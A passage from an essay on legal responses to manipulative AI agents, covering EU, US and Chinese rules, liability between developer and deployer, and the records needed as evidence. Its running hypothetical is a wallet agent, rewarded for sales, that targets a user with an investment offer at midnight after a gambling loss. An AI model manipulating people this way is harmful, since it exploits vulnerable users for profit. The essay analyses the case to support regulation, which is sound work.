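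The proposal also has rules for AI agents that make contracts on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* describes three settings that consumers would have to choose between when they first use such an agent: approve every contract, approve only certain kinds, or let the agent act alone. If the wallet could buy funds by itself, these settings would give users real control over its purchases. But an agent that has to ask for approval can still nudge users through how and when it asks, so the general ban on manipulation would still matter.

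### The United States and China

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the €5 overdraft fees would fit this test better than they fit the AI Act. But the wallet company could argue that users can avoid the harm by tapping "no".

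The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of this general law, but it can fine one for breaking an FTC order or certain more specific laws. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty, to settle charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Investigators in that case could look at fixed screens, which an adaptive agent rarely has.

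California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. New York's law requires similar safeguards for users at risk and regular reminders that the companion isn't human, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. As passed, neither law bans the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Both also exclude chatbots used only for customer service, so they probably wouldn't cover the wallet's assistant.

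China has gone further in regulating what companies may design algorithms to do. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have forbidden companies to use models that induce addiction or excessive spending. They also require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations. These rules would apply to the wallet's ranking of funds, and they don't require proof that any particular user suffered serious harm. The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), but regulators can also order a company to suspend parts of its service.

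In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and the use of algorithms or "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions. Providers could not make dependence a design goal or obstruct users who wanted to leave, and they had to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Penalties ranged from warnings to suspension of the service. The draft addresses the system's goal more directly than the American laws do, but its wording gives a regulator wide discretion to judge which decisions are unreasonable.

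### Who answers for the midnight offer

Suppose that, in the case of the user who locked away €4,000 after a gambling loss, a model developer trained the language model that wrote the message and the wallet company built the agent that chose the fund and the time.

The AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. The wallet company would probably be both. It set the agent's reward and limits, so it was best placed to prevent the harm. If a bank offered the wallet to its own customers, the bank would be a deployer too, and having bought the software from someone else would not excuse it.

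The model developer has less to answer for, because the sentence "Your future starts with one decision" is harmless in most contexts and the developer had no access to the betting payments. The rules that AI companies set for their models can make such messages less likely, but they don't give a model the reason another program requested one at 12:40. The Commission still expects providers of general-purpose AI to build in reasonable safeguards, exclude banned uses in their contracts and give deployers suitable instructions. A developer that ignored reports of manipulation, or trained its model to flatter people into buying, could share the responsibility.

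A court might find the user careless for tapping "yes" and reduce any compensation. But it would be unfair to put most of the blame on them, since the Commission accepts that people may be unable to resist a manipulative technique even when they recognise it.

Even if a regulator fined the company, the user would not automatically get the money back. The AI Act lets anyone complain to an authority, but it leaves compensation to other laws. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. The Commission proposed another directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The user would have to rely mainly on consumer law, financial regulation or national contract and negligence law.

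### Proof when everyone gets a different message

When a company sends everyone the same misleading letter, one copy can be enough to start a case. But a screenshot of the midnight offer would prove very little, because it would show only a polite description of a legal investment, and not the gambling loss, the reward for sales or the quiet messages that went to other users.

A regulator would need to establish what the agent did and whether that was likely to distort people's decisions. A claimant would also have to prove a personal loss. Both could use the same records.

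| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The message, the screen around it and the time | What the user saw and what the wallet left out |
| The data behind that choice | Whether the gambling loss influenced the offer |
| The other nudges available and the odds of each | Whether the offer changed what people did |
| The reward and the date of every change to it | What the company had set the agent to increase |
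| A saved copy of the agent and its instructions | Whether it would still send the offer without the loss |
| Fees, withdrawals and complaints afterwards | How much harm followed and when the company could have noticed |

The odds are the least familiar item but may be the most useful, because an agent that explores makes some of its choices at random, which creates a comparison group. Suppose the records cover 10,000 nights on which users lost money gambling. The agent sent an offer on 8,000 of those nights, chosen at random, and nothing on the other 2,000. Users bought the fund on 480 (6%) of the nights with an offer and 10 (0.5%) of the nights without one. Without the offers, users would probably have bought it on about 40 of the 8,000 nights, so the offers produced about 440 of the 480 purchases.

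By this calculation, there is about a 92% chance that the offer caused a typical buyer's purchase. A court that applies a more-likely-than-not standard might accept this, although the company could present evidence that a particular user had planned to invest anyway. The calculation works only if the agent made its choices at random or recorded the odds of each choice so that an analyst could correct for them. Without such records, the company could argue that people who gamble late at night simply like risky investments.

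The law does not generally require a nudging agent to keep all these records. The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that score credit but not those that suggest a savings account. Because the wallet sells investments, financial rules would require the company to check that a recommended product suits the customer and to keep records of its service. An agent that sells trainers or keeps people talking to a companion has no such duty. Data protection law lets users request their own data, but not other users' messages for comparison.

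Detailed records also create a risk, because a file that links millions of people to their gambling losses would be valuable to a thief or an unscrupulous marketing department. The company could reduce this risk by encrypting the file, blocking the agent's access to it and deleting it after a fixed period. That period should be long enough for harm to appear, so three months would be too short for a ten-year fund. A rule would also have to cover companies that keep no records. If a missing record counted against the company in a dispute, the company could not gain by deleting evidence.

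### Whether to leave small harms to guidance

Regulators have good reasons not to punish every nudge that leaves somebody slightly worse off. The savings default could still do more good than harm. If the company risked a fine of 7% of its turnover for this, it might drop both the default and its overdraft warnings. Bermúdez and colleagues similarly argue that a very broad definition of manipulation in the ban would require extensive checks of any AI system that affects people's decisions. Regulators would also have less time for serious cases. Voluntary guidance, such as the standards that ISO and IEEE are drafting, can deal with small problems more cheaply and give companies room to experiment.

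But an agent with a million users can do a small harm to each person without anyone complaining. Hardly anybody would go to court over €5. The company may earn part of that €1 million in fees and has little reason to follow guidance that would reduce its income. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates that its proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. She adds that consumer law already prohibited dark patterns in many cases, but they kept spreading because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments.

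A small loss per person is therefore a poor reason for the law to leave a harm alone. Consumer law can deal with small losses through refunds and modest fines, and EU rules allow approved consumer groups to bring a case on behalf of many people. Voluntary guidance is much better suited to harms that are hard to define, such as an assistant becoming a little less friendly after a refusal, than to overdraft fees, which the company can count in its own database.
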